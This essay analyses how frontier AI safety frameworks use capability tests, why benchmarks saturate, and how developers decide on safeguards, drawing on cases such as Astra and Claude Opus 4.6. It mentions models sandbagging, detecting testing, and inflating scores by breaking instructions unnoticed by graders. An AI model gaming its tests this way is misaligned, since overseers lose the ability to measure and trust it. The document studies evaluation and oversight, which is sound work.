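# What AI safety frameworks should commit to when their capability tests stop being informative

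## Capability thresholds and the tests that trigger them

In a frontier AI safety framework, a company that builds advanced AI models sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in a model and what protections it will apply if it finds them. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and other companies have followed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists twelve developers with such a framework in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI.

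The core of an AI safety framework is a promise to apply certain safeguards if a model can do a certain thing. The capability threshold is the condition in that promise, a written description of an ability that would make severe harm more likely. A safeguard is any measure that keeps the ability from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for misuse, vetting customers or protecting the model's files from theft. Writing down the condition in advance lets a company release weak models without costly protections. It also commits the company, loosely or tightly depending on the wording, before it knows how much money a strong model would bring in.

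For a long time, models did not meet the condition. As late as April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stated that even the company's most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. Developers need a test to support such a claim, but they can't give a model to a novice and wait to see whether the novice produces a pathogen. They measure something related instead, usually with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks that the developer scores in the same way for every model. OpenAI's biological tests, for example, cover five stages of making a weapon (ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release) and include questions on how to troubleshoot the laboratory work. These benchmarks measure what the model can do alone, whereas the threshold concerns uplift, which is how much more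 a person can do with the model than without it.

Developers publish the results in two kinds of document. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A risk report is a written argument about the total risk from a developer's models. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, whether or not it is releasing a new model.

### Astra, from threat model to release

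OpenAI's model Astra went through the sequence in the summer of 2026. The sequence starts long before any test, with a threat model that describes who could cause severe harm with a given ability, and how. OpenAI calls harm "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In cybersecurity, it worries that someone acting alone with a model that can find and exploit holes in any software could break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself.

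OpenAI drew two thresholds from that threat model. A model is "High" if it automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if, equipped with tools, it can develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a stated goal. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while a Critical model is still in development.

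OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that a few days of internal evaluations had shown significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. Based on those results and expert assessments, the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, which is a weaker claim than finding that it had. OpenAI made that finding after further evaluations, and *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

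OpenAI's 2025 framework lists no safeguards for the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified some, and OpenAI expected at the time to revise the framework before any model reached that level. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework and had paused a significant number of Astra-related research workloads until they could meet a tougher security standard, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI tied Astra's release to stronger safeguards against both misuse by users and misbehaviour by the model itself.

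Developers can choose to release a model or hold it back. On 5 November OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers access to GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rated Critical (CNA, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*). It held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, saying it needed more time to meet its own standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

### Three frameworks side by side

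Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since 8 July 2026. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is the oldest of the three texts, and OpenAI was still rating models by that version's levels in November 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current text | Version 3.4, July 2026 | Version 2, April 2025; rewrite announced August 2026 | Version 3.1, April 2026 |
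| Name for thresholds | Capability or usage thresholds | High and Critical capability thresholds | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels below some of them |
| Chemical and biological weapons | One threshold for known weapons, one for novel weapons | High for known threats, Critical for novel threats or synthesis without human help | Critical and Tracked levels |
| Cyber attack | No threshold | High and Critical | A risk domain of its own |
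| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | One domain together with misalignment |
| Evidence | Internal and external evaluations, argued through in a risk report | Automated tests, then in-depth ones | Early-warning evaluations within a wider assessment |
| Who decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or a delegate, on the advice of an internal group | An internal governance body |

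Anthropic and OpenAI set nearly the same lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's is met if a model can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's is met if a model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools available in 2021, to novices who want to create a known threat. Their higher thresholds differ more. Anthropic's is met if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a few hundred world-leading specialists to produce a weapon whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI's is met if the model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can complete the whole synthesis without human involvement when connected to laboratory equipment. None of these definitions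 includes a test score, so someone has to decide what score counts as "significantly help".

The thresholds for automated AI research are more quantitative. Anthropic would consider its threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress ran at twice the pace it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that automation was plausibly a substantial cause and further acceleration was likely. Doubling the pace squares the yearly growth factor. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the effective scale of training grows 9 times, and in a year at double pace it would grow 81 times. OpenAI sets its High threshold at an effect equal to giving each of its researchers a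 capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It sets its Critical threshold at a superhuman research agent, or at a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A lasting threefold speed-up could therefore meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's Critical threshold, though the comparison is rough because the baselines differ.

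Whether a model's cyber attack abilities trigger a threshold depends on which company's framework applies. Astra's abilities triggered OpenAI's most serious level, although Anthropic's table has no row for them. OpenAI tracks a category only if it meets five criteria, including that the company can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for harm. Nuclear weapons don't qualify, partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, so OpenAI keeps them on a separate list for research. Requiring that a danger be measurable was reasonable when the framework was new, but it makes the list of tracked dangers depend on the tests continuing to work.

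Google DeepMind describes its Critical Capability Levels as the threats that warrant its most rigorous governance. Google DeepMind (2025) recently added lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, in certain domains. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, places these tiers below the company's red lines for misalignment and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model that is becoming more capable therefore crosses a tracked level before it reaches the red line.

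Companies also differ in how firmly they commit to the safeguards that a crossed threshold triggers. OpenAI words its safeguards as requirements. Anthropic has dropped its earlier pledge to hold models back until safeguards were adequate. Its table separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide part on its own. It mostly recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely.

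Insiders make the judgement at all three companies. Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who carries out the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. The board and the Trust must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models pose anyway. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, whose members the leadership appoints for one-year terms, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The CEO or a delegate decides, with or without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. According to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by a service that tracks company policy changes, an internal governance body at Google DeepMind must approve a safety case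 (a documented argument that the model is safe enough) before wide release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new tracked levels but calls the governance section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgement.

### Cheap tests first, slow tests after

OpenAI divides its tests into two tiers. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated, and every model the framework covers goes through them before release. OpenAI gives them "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance to indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. "Deep Dives" are slower and cost more. They can include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, consultations with specialists, evaluations by outside organisations, and studies in a wet laboratory, where people handle real biological material.

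The automated results go into a report to the Safety Advisory Group, which can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model stayed below the indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further. A high score may lead to months of further work.

OpenAI says it relies on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases, which became possible when advances in reasoning let it improve models with less new training. Benchmarks suit this pace because they are cheap and quick to run, and a developer can repeat the same tasks on the next model and compare the results. Anthropic had already found that its first policy, which called for a full round of evaluations every three months, pushed teams to test frequently at the expense of thoroughness. One round still finished three days late, as Anthropic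 (2026) disclosed in its review of the first year. In October 2024 it changed the interval to six months or a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), whichever came first. It also stopped naming its tests in advance, because the most accurate ones changed too often for its board to approve each of them. Instead, it required an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from the threshold.

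Google DeepMind also reports other evidence alongside its scores. For a single group of weapons, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on threat modelling, each kind of capability level, "additional static evaluations" and independent external testing.

Developers can rely so heavily on an inexpensive test because a low score is more informative than a high one. A benchmark usually covers skills that are necessary but not sufficient for the dangerous task. A model that cannot work out why a laboratory procedure failed will be a poor guide for someone trying to grow a pathogen. Even a model with that skill may be a poor guide, because the person must also obtain materials, handle them and recognise mistakes that no written question describes.

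Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a dangerous model passes the test 95% of the time, a harmless one passes 40% of the time, and the model being tested has a 20% chance of being dangerous before the test. A fail lowers that chance to about 2%. A pass raises it to about 37%, which justifies further investigation but is far from proof. If harmless models improve until they pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the chance only from 20% to about 21%. The test then provides almost no information, which is called saturation.

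How much a low score shows depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities. OpenAI runs its capability tests on the strongest settings, with a version of the model that almost never refuses and the best supporting software available, and it still treats the result as a lower bound on what people might later get the model to do. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If that happens, OpenAI plans to find a test that defeats the behaviour, or else to replace the measured score with a conservative upper bound.

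## How a benchmark stops informing the decision

Statisticians use the likelihood ratio to measure how much a test result should change someone's mind. For a safety framework, it is the chance of getting the result if a model has crossed a capability threshold, divided by the chance of getting it if the model hasn't. A ratio far above 1 is evidence that the model has crossed the threshold, a ratio far below 1 is evidence that it hasn't, and a ratio close to 1 is hardly evidence either way.

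To calculate the probability of a crossing after the test, we first divide its prior probability (the probability before the test) by the prior probability of no crossing. We then multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio and convert the result back into a probability.

Suppose the prior is 20%, as in the earlier example, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. On a good test, 5% of models above the threshold and 90% of models below it score low. On a saturated test, 99% of models above the threshold and 95% of models below it score high. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

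| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a crossing afterwards | How often the result occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, low score | 0.05/0.90 = 0.056 | 1.4% | 73% |
| Good test, high score | 0.95/0.10 = 9.5 | 70% | 27% |
| Saturated test, low score | 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 | 4.8% | 4% |
| Saturated test, high score | 0.99/0.95 = 1.04 | 21% | 96% |

A developer could reasonably conclude from a score of 1.4% that its model has not reached the threshold. After a high score on the saturated test, the developer knows no more about whether the model has reached it than before the test. A low score would still be informative, but models almost never get one.

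Running more saturated tests doesn't help, and no number of high scores can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. Even if ten such tests were independent, high scores on all of them would raise the probability that it has to about 27%, because each test's likelihood ratio is slightly above 1.

The result also depends on the prior. If the developer starts from 50% instead of 20%, a low score on the good test leaves a 5.3% probability that the model is above the threshold. A developer that found its last model close to a threshold has reason to start with a higher prior for the next one, so a low score gives less reassurance over time, even if the test stays good. The likelihoods are also partly guesswork, because measuring them would require models already known to be above the threshold.

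### Four faults and their remedies

The most familiar problem is that models reach the top of the scale. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved about 100% of the challenges it attempted in Cybench, a public set of hacking exercises, when it had 30 tries at each. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress or give meaningful signals about future models. The remedy is a harder set of tasks. Anthropic also called a second benchmark, CyberGym, saturated, although the model solved only 66% of it at the first attempt. That score is too low to count as saturation unless the remaining tasks measure little that matters.

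A test can also be easier than the threat it stands for because it covers only some of the skills the threat requires. Harder tasks of the same kind don't close this gap, so the developer has to measure something closer to the threat, such as what people achieve with the model over days or weeks. Lax grading also makes a test easier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 reports that recent models had been getting inflated scores on two versions of a code-optimisation task by breaking the instructions in ways the grader did not reject. Anthropic stopped trusting both versions.

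Sometimes a test's answers were in the model's training data. Anthropic tries to prevent this by removing documents that match a test's questions and answers, overlap heavily with a test, or carry a "canary string", a marker that test writers insert for this purpose. On one question from a mathematics competition for American high-school students, Opus 4.5 reached the fraction 27,903/32,768 and then had to add the numerator and denominator, which sum to 60,671. The model wrote 237, which was the right answer to the question but did not follow from its working. Anthropic took this as a sign of memorisation, and found that rephrased questions, official solutions and answers generated by other models had survived the filters. New questions that have never been online fix this fault. Anthropic reported the problem for a mathematics test but not for its tests of dangerous capabilities.

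The last fault is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. In version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. Ceilings, easy proxies and memorised answers make high scores less informative, but a model that holds back makes low scores less informative, and developers use low scores to rule thresholds out. If 60% of the models above the threshold scored low on the good test in the example, instead of 5%, a low score would reduce the probability that a model is above the threshold only from 20% to 14%. New questions don't solve this, so developers need evidence that the model was trying, and test conditions that it can't easily tell apart from ordinary use.

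Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing Opus 4.6 and to analyse the results. Anthropic did not think this posed a significant risk with that model, because it had found no evidence that the model had coherent, dangerous goals. But it worried that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### The AI research tests run out

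Anthropic's policy at the time defined a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. (The current threshold, which concerns the company's whole research staff, came later.) To test for it, Anthropic relied mostly on what it calls rule-out evaluations. If a model does badly on one of these, the company can be confident that the model is below the threshold. Doing well means that the test can no longer rule out that the model has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't show that the model has. Showing that would require a rule-in evaluation, which sets a higher bar and requires consistent success.

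A score below a rule-out mark is meant to show that a model has not reached a capability threshold. In November 2025, Opus 4.5 reached most of these marks. It did so on most tasks in one suite, which involved speeding up machine-learning code and training small models. A second suite consisted of scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic's staff had worked on. Anthropic had set the mark for this suite at 0.6, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.604.

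Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but warned that "confidently ruling out these thresholds is becoming increasingly difficult." Besides citing staff opinion, it argued that the model had only just reached the marks and that the tests consisted of short tasks a junior researcher might meet on any given day. The researcher's job also requires staying on course for weeks, working with colleagues and judging what matters. Anthropic expected that models would soon solve every well-defined short task that human experts can. If so, adding more short tasks would keep the tests informative only briefly.

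The first reason is weaker than the second. A score of 0.604 is barely above 0.6, but Anthropic itself had chosen 0.6 as the point above which the test could no longer rule anything out. The small margin may indicate something about the model's general level, but it doesn't justify the confidence that a score below 0.6 would have justified.

Three months later, Opus 4.6 scored 0.612 on the research suite. One task in the coding suite involved getting better results out of a weaker model. Opus 4.6's average score on that task passed the mark, whereas only Opus 4.5's best score had passed it. Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence for ruling out the threshold. It reported the coding suite's results for completeness and said it was discontinuing the suite.

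One task asks the model to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a human expert needs about 8 hours to achieve a 200-fold speed-up and about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold one. With the usual supporting software, or scaffold, Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up, just short of the 8-hour level. With an experimental scaffold, it achieved 427-fold, well past the 40-hour level. If a threshold takes into account better scaffolds expected in the near future, it is hard to check with tests that use current ones.

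Some of the tests still had headroom. Opus 4.6 had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, and its compiler passed 66% of the harder checks, below the 90% that Anthropic equates with 40 hours of human work. Opus 4.5 had passed 69%. On 45 difficult software-repair problems, Opus 4.6 solved 21.24 on average and Opus 4.5 solved 21. Read strictly, such results are evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic did not rest its decision on any automated test. The two models also scored about the same on these tests despite clearly different results elsewhere, which suggests that a test can stop registering improvement before any model reaches the top score.

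### Asking the staff instead

With the tests exhausted, Anthropic based its decision mainly on surveys of its own technical employees. The two surveys were quite different.

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 18 people, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool | 16 people, deliberately including lighter users |
| Central question | Can the model completely automate a junior machine-learning researcher? | Would it more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of better scaffolding and tools? |
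| Mark set in advance | Under half say yes, and the median productivity boost is below threefold | None |
| First answers | None thought it crossed the threshold; two called it a near-complete replacement, with caveats | 11 unlikely, 3 likely, 2 already possible |
| Reported result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16, after follow-up |
| Productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152% |

Anthropic's argument for widening the sample was that heavy users may do work that happens to be easy to automate, so asking only them could exaggerate how much of the company's research a model can take over. But people who rarely use the model may not know what it can do. Because the samples differ, the lower mean in February doesn't show that the newer model was less useful.

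Five of the sixteen people first gave answers suggesting that the model could already replace a junior researcher or would be able to within three months. Anthropic followed up with all five, partly because several had contradicted themselves, for instance by doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with help. It reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection.

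METR examined the survey because Anthropic's February risk report also relied on it. The most damaging objection in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is that the lowest probability a respondent could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 2% would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45%, so no pattern of replies to that question could have shown that the chance was very low. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

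METR also criticized the follow-up. Anthropic had followed up only with the people whose answers implied more risk, and people may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than on a form. METR saw summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think the pressure was strong. But one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. An accurate summary would have been fifteen people below 50% and one who didn't answer the question.

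The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey named the threshold in its title, stated in its opening line that the answers would be one of the main inputs to the decision, and included a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered the wording and the small sample minor issues. It was more concerned that employees may not be able to judge such things at all, because its earlier trials with software developers had shown that people estimate AI's effect on their work poorly.

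A survey about full replacement could also miss a dramatic speed-up in AI progress, however well the survey is written, because the speed-up could come before a model replaces anyone completely. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, the survey could still come back negative.

The survey is weak evidence, but it has some value. Opus 4.6 would have passed the November rule on the February answers people gave before the follow-up, setting aside the difference in the question asked. Five of sixteen is 31%, which is under half, and a median gain of 100% is a twofold boost, below the threefold limit. The survey supports the claim that most of these employees didn't expect the model to replace a junior colleague soon, but not that the chance was tiny.

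METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It relied substantially on its own evaluations and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. That record is good evidence, but it comes too late to help with the decision to release.

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with the safeguards it chose, and that every other developer's system was worse. He was still alarmed that the company relied on a staff survey to go ahead after its usual method had failed. The LessWrong version of his essay, *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, says that if a model aces every test for a property, the developer should either presume the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. Presuming the property goes too far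 if the tests only covered necessary skills, as the 21% in the example shows. It is hard to argue with admitting the need for better tests, since Anthropic had said in November that its tests were close to exhausted and in February still had no replacement good enough to base the decision on.

### Biology benchmarks

Biology tests also stopped informing the decision at about the same time. Anthropic was already applying the safeguards for its lower biological threshold, so the open question was whether a model had reached the higher one, CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). That threshold covered substantial help to state weapons programmes with moderate resources.

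LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions on laboratory research, comes with human scores for comparison. Anthropic ran four of its tasks on Opus 4.5. The model got 91% on understanding protocols, 85% on DNA sequences and 76% on cloning, all above the human baseline. It fell short only at interpreting figures, with 69%. In the next system card, Anthropic left out the tests that had saturated during the evaluation of Opus 4.5, and LAB-Bench is missing from its tables of biological risk tests. The remaining ones gave these results:

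| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | 0.477 | 0.483 | Experts average 0.221 |
| Long virology task, influenza | 0.845 | 0.79 | Below 0.5 rules out the lower threshold; above 0.8 rules it in |
| Long virology task, SARS coronavirus | 0.912 | 0.90 | The same |
| "Creative biology" questions | 0.524 | 0.603 | Biology PhDs scored 0.14 on a subset |
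| Short computational tasks, rule-out marks passed | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | Lower-bound marks set with outside partners |

Both models scored more than twice as high as the experts on the virology questions. The remaining room on the scale doesn't help much, because Anthropic had set the threshold at expert level and the models were already far past it. No one knows how a score of 0.48 translates into help for a state programme that already employs virologists, and harder virology questions wouldn't fix that flaw in the proxy.

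Another symptom is that Opus 4.6, which Anthropic described as its strongest biology model to date, did slightly worse than its predecessor on both long virology tasks. Near the top of a scale, small differences in score may reflect chance more than ability.

The creative biology questions are meant as a weak stand-in for designing new biological agents, and Anthropic would expect a model that fails them to be no help with that. But Anthropic didn't know what score should count as a pass, so it could only compare each model with the previous one. It likened the danger to boiling a frog, because if every model is only a little better than the last, each comparison can look reassuring while the models pass an important threshold. Anthropic therefore declined to treat the questions as strong evidence for ruling out CBRN-4.

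One automated test still gave a negative result. Models could design DNA fragments that would assemble properly, or fragments that evaded DNA suppliers' screening, but none could reliably design fragments that did both. But Anthropic used that test for the lower threshold. For CBRN-4, it said its automated benchmarks were largely saturated, and it relied primarily on uplift trials and on experts who tried to get dangerous help from the model. These figures all come from one company's tests of its own models, so they don't establish how informative the same benchmarks remain at other companies.

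### Between low risk and high risk

In February 2026 Anthropic placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" for AI research, where it was difficult to cleanly rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold and unclear how far the model was from it. Anthropic called its case for ruling out the threshold more tenuous than for any previous model, and thought it highly probable that models in the near future could cross it. A few days later, Anthropic added on its policy page that ruling out the threshold took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like."

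Anthropic describes the same problem with its biology results. The company had argued that risk was low because its models failed certain tests. Once models passed, it could no longer make that argument, but passing the tests didn't show that risk was high either.

The way developers build tests makes this zone wider than it has to be. By Anthropic's own count, most of its evaluations are designed to rule out a dangerous capability. These are easier to write, and they are enough while models are weak enough to fail them. Once models pass them, the developer has few tests left that could show a model has crossed the threshold. In the example, the developer can no longer get the result that would lower the estimate from 20% to 1.4%, and it never had a test that could raise it to 95%.

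A developer can go a long time without being able to show that a risk is either low or high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Nine months later, after considerable work, there was still no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Anthropic also said in its rewritten policy that it couldn't specify in advance which evaluations would determine whether a threshold had been passed.

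When tests can neither confirm nor rule out that a model has crossed a capability threshold, the framework's wording determines whether the developer must add safeguards. The developer must add them immediately if the framework requires them whenever a crossing can't be ruled out, but not if it requires them only after a finding that the model has crossed.

### What old benchmarks are still good for

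Saturated benchmarks can still help detect problems. If a new version of a model fails questions that every recent version has answered correctly, the training may have damaged the model, the test software may have broken, or the model may not be using its full ability. When Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 with other models across its automated AI research tests, it found grading failures and problems with the format of submissions that could have distorted scores.

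Anthropic's biology uplift trials and expert testing took too long to run on the final version of Opus 4.6, so it ran them on an earlier snapshot. It then relied on automated tests to argue that the two versions had comparable dangerous abilities. This works well if the tests can detect differences at that level of ability. If both versions score near the maximum, their scores would be similar whether or not the later version had improved in ways that matter.

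The best reason to keep an old benchmark is to test weaker models, since saturation depends on which models take the test. A small model may still fail questions that the company's largest model always gets right, and its low score is then as informative as ever, provided the score reflects the model's full ability. A developer can keep using the benchmark to clear its small models after dropping it from the safety case for its largest one.

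## Treating a threshold as crossed when tests cannot rule it out

A developer whose tests have saturated still has to decide how to protect its strongest model. It can apply the next tier of safeguards until it shows that the model is below the capability threshold, or leave them off until it shows that the model is above it. The choice matters little while the tests work, because both defaults lead to the same safeguards for most models.

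Precautionary treatment means applying a threshold's safeguards without first establishing that the model has crossed it. This requires no new evidence, so a developer whose safeguards are ready can fall back on it immediately. Harder benchmarks, uplift trials and pauses take longer or cost more, so they are worth committing to only if they improve on this fallback.

### Who has to prove what

Anthropic wrote the precautionary default into version 2.2 of its policy, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026. To keep a model on the baseline safeguards, the company had to argue that it had identified the most likely ways of causing harm with the model and provide strong test evidence that the model lacked the skills they required. It also had to show that realistic attackers couldn't get much more out of the model than the tests had, even if they stole it, and forecast how much the results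 would improve before the next round of tests. If it couldn't make this case, Anthropic would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold", adding the required safeguards and checking whether the model also needed the tier above. Anthropic anticipated in a footnote that it might be unable to rule out a threshold for a substantial period, even with models that were not demonstrably close to it.

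OpenAI attaches its safeguards to models that "reach" a threshold. Read literally, this means a model doesn't need the safeguards when tests cannot settle whether it has crossed the threshold, which is the opposite of treating the threshold as crossed. In November 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but not High, so it applied no High cyber safeguards. OpenAI had grounds for ruling the threshold out, though the decision may look like an application of the literal reading. It later disclosed that its earlier models each fell short on at least one of the tests it considers necessary for High.

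Anthropic itself came closer to the opposite default in February 2026, when it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its AI research threshold, although most of its automated tests could no longer rule that out and it was relying on a staff survey. Version 2.2 was still in force, and a strict reader could say Anthropic had not made the case it required. The practical difference was small, because a crossing would have required stronger security, which Anthropic was already applying, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk anyway, because it didn't want to rely solely on subjective assessments like the survey.

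### Four precedents

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections in May 2025, without having determined that the model required them. It had cleared an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, for the baseline tier below ASL-3, but that model had improved on tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic therefore decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model whether or not tests showed that the model needed them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company wanted the protections ready before it needed them and expected to have to refine them in use.

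The evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 5 or more meant significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less was acceptable. The result was within the acceptable range, and every participant made at least one critical error, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule out the threshold. On the two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83, just above the rule-in mark, and 0.72, just below it. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte found substantially more risk in parts of acquiring a weapon, but also mistakes that would have stopped many attackers.

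Claude Sonnet 4 went through the same tests, had a ratio of 1.70 in the trial, and stayed on the baseline safeguards, so the precautionary default didn't put every new model into the higher tier. Ho and Berg, writing for the research group Epoch AI, asked whether evaluations of this kind measure the risk that amateurs will develop biological weapons. Doubts about the tests are a reason to add safeguards under the precautionary default, but would leave them off under the opposite default.

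The new measures included classifiers, separate models that monitor conversations and block dangerous biological help. Anthropic also put more than 100 security controls around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run the model without its protections. One control limits how fast data can leave the system, so that copying something as large as a model takes long enough to notice. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold, but this was still unresolved nine months later.

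In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run programs for its user, as High in biology. OpenAI acknowledged in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The model's predecessors had already been close to High, and OpenAI reasoned that several gains that each looked minor could together carry a model across the threshold. This reasoning addresses the boiling-frog problem that Anthropic had described.

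ChatGPT agent's gains were uneven. It correctly answered four of ten questions that require searching the scientific literature and that the earlier model o3 usually got wrong; o3 averaged 1.5. It did worse than the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory procedures. Seven specialists who tried it thought it could considerably help people with laboratory experience, but they also found errors that could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. Fortune (2025) quoted Boaz Barak of OpenAI as calling it "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

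OpenAI used a more explicit trigger when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required attackers to find advanced exploits, carry an attack through from start to finish, and work consistently. OpenAI chose one benchmark for each skill and set "canary thresholds", scores that any High model should reach but that a weaker model might reach too. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to reach all three. It succeeded in 12 of 15 simulated network attacks and found and exploited web vulnerabilities 90% of the time, compared with 8 of 15 and 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.

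The three tests are necessary but not sufficient for High capability, so passing them meant that OpenAI could no longer rule out High, not that the model had reached it. Some evidence suggested that it had not. The model failed a scenario that required it to evade a network's defences, and it solved none of the multi-stage challenges in a separate suite run by Irregular, an outside security company. OpenAI applied the safeguards anyway. Its CEO, Sam Altman, was less careful about the distinction, calling the model the company's first that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

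OpenAI took 25 days to resolve its uncertainty about Astra. On 7 August, it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the Critical level. It had rated no earlier model above High. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary, but by 1 September OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the threshold. It had restricted work on the model in the meantime. The uncertainty was resolved quickly probably partly because testers can let a model attack real software in a closed environment, whereas nobody can ethically test whether a model would help a novice finish a biological weapon.

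Astra is the only one of the four models for which the developer later announced that the threshold had been met. The other three decisions may still have been right, since a precaution can be worthwhile even if the danger turns out to be absent.

### When the safeguards are worth their cost

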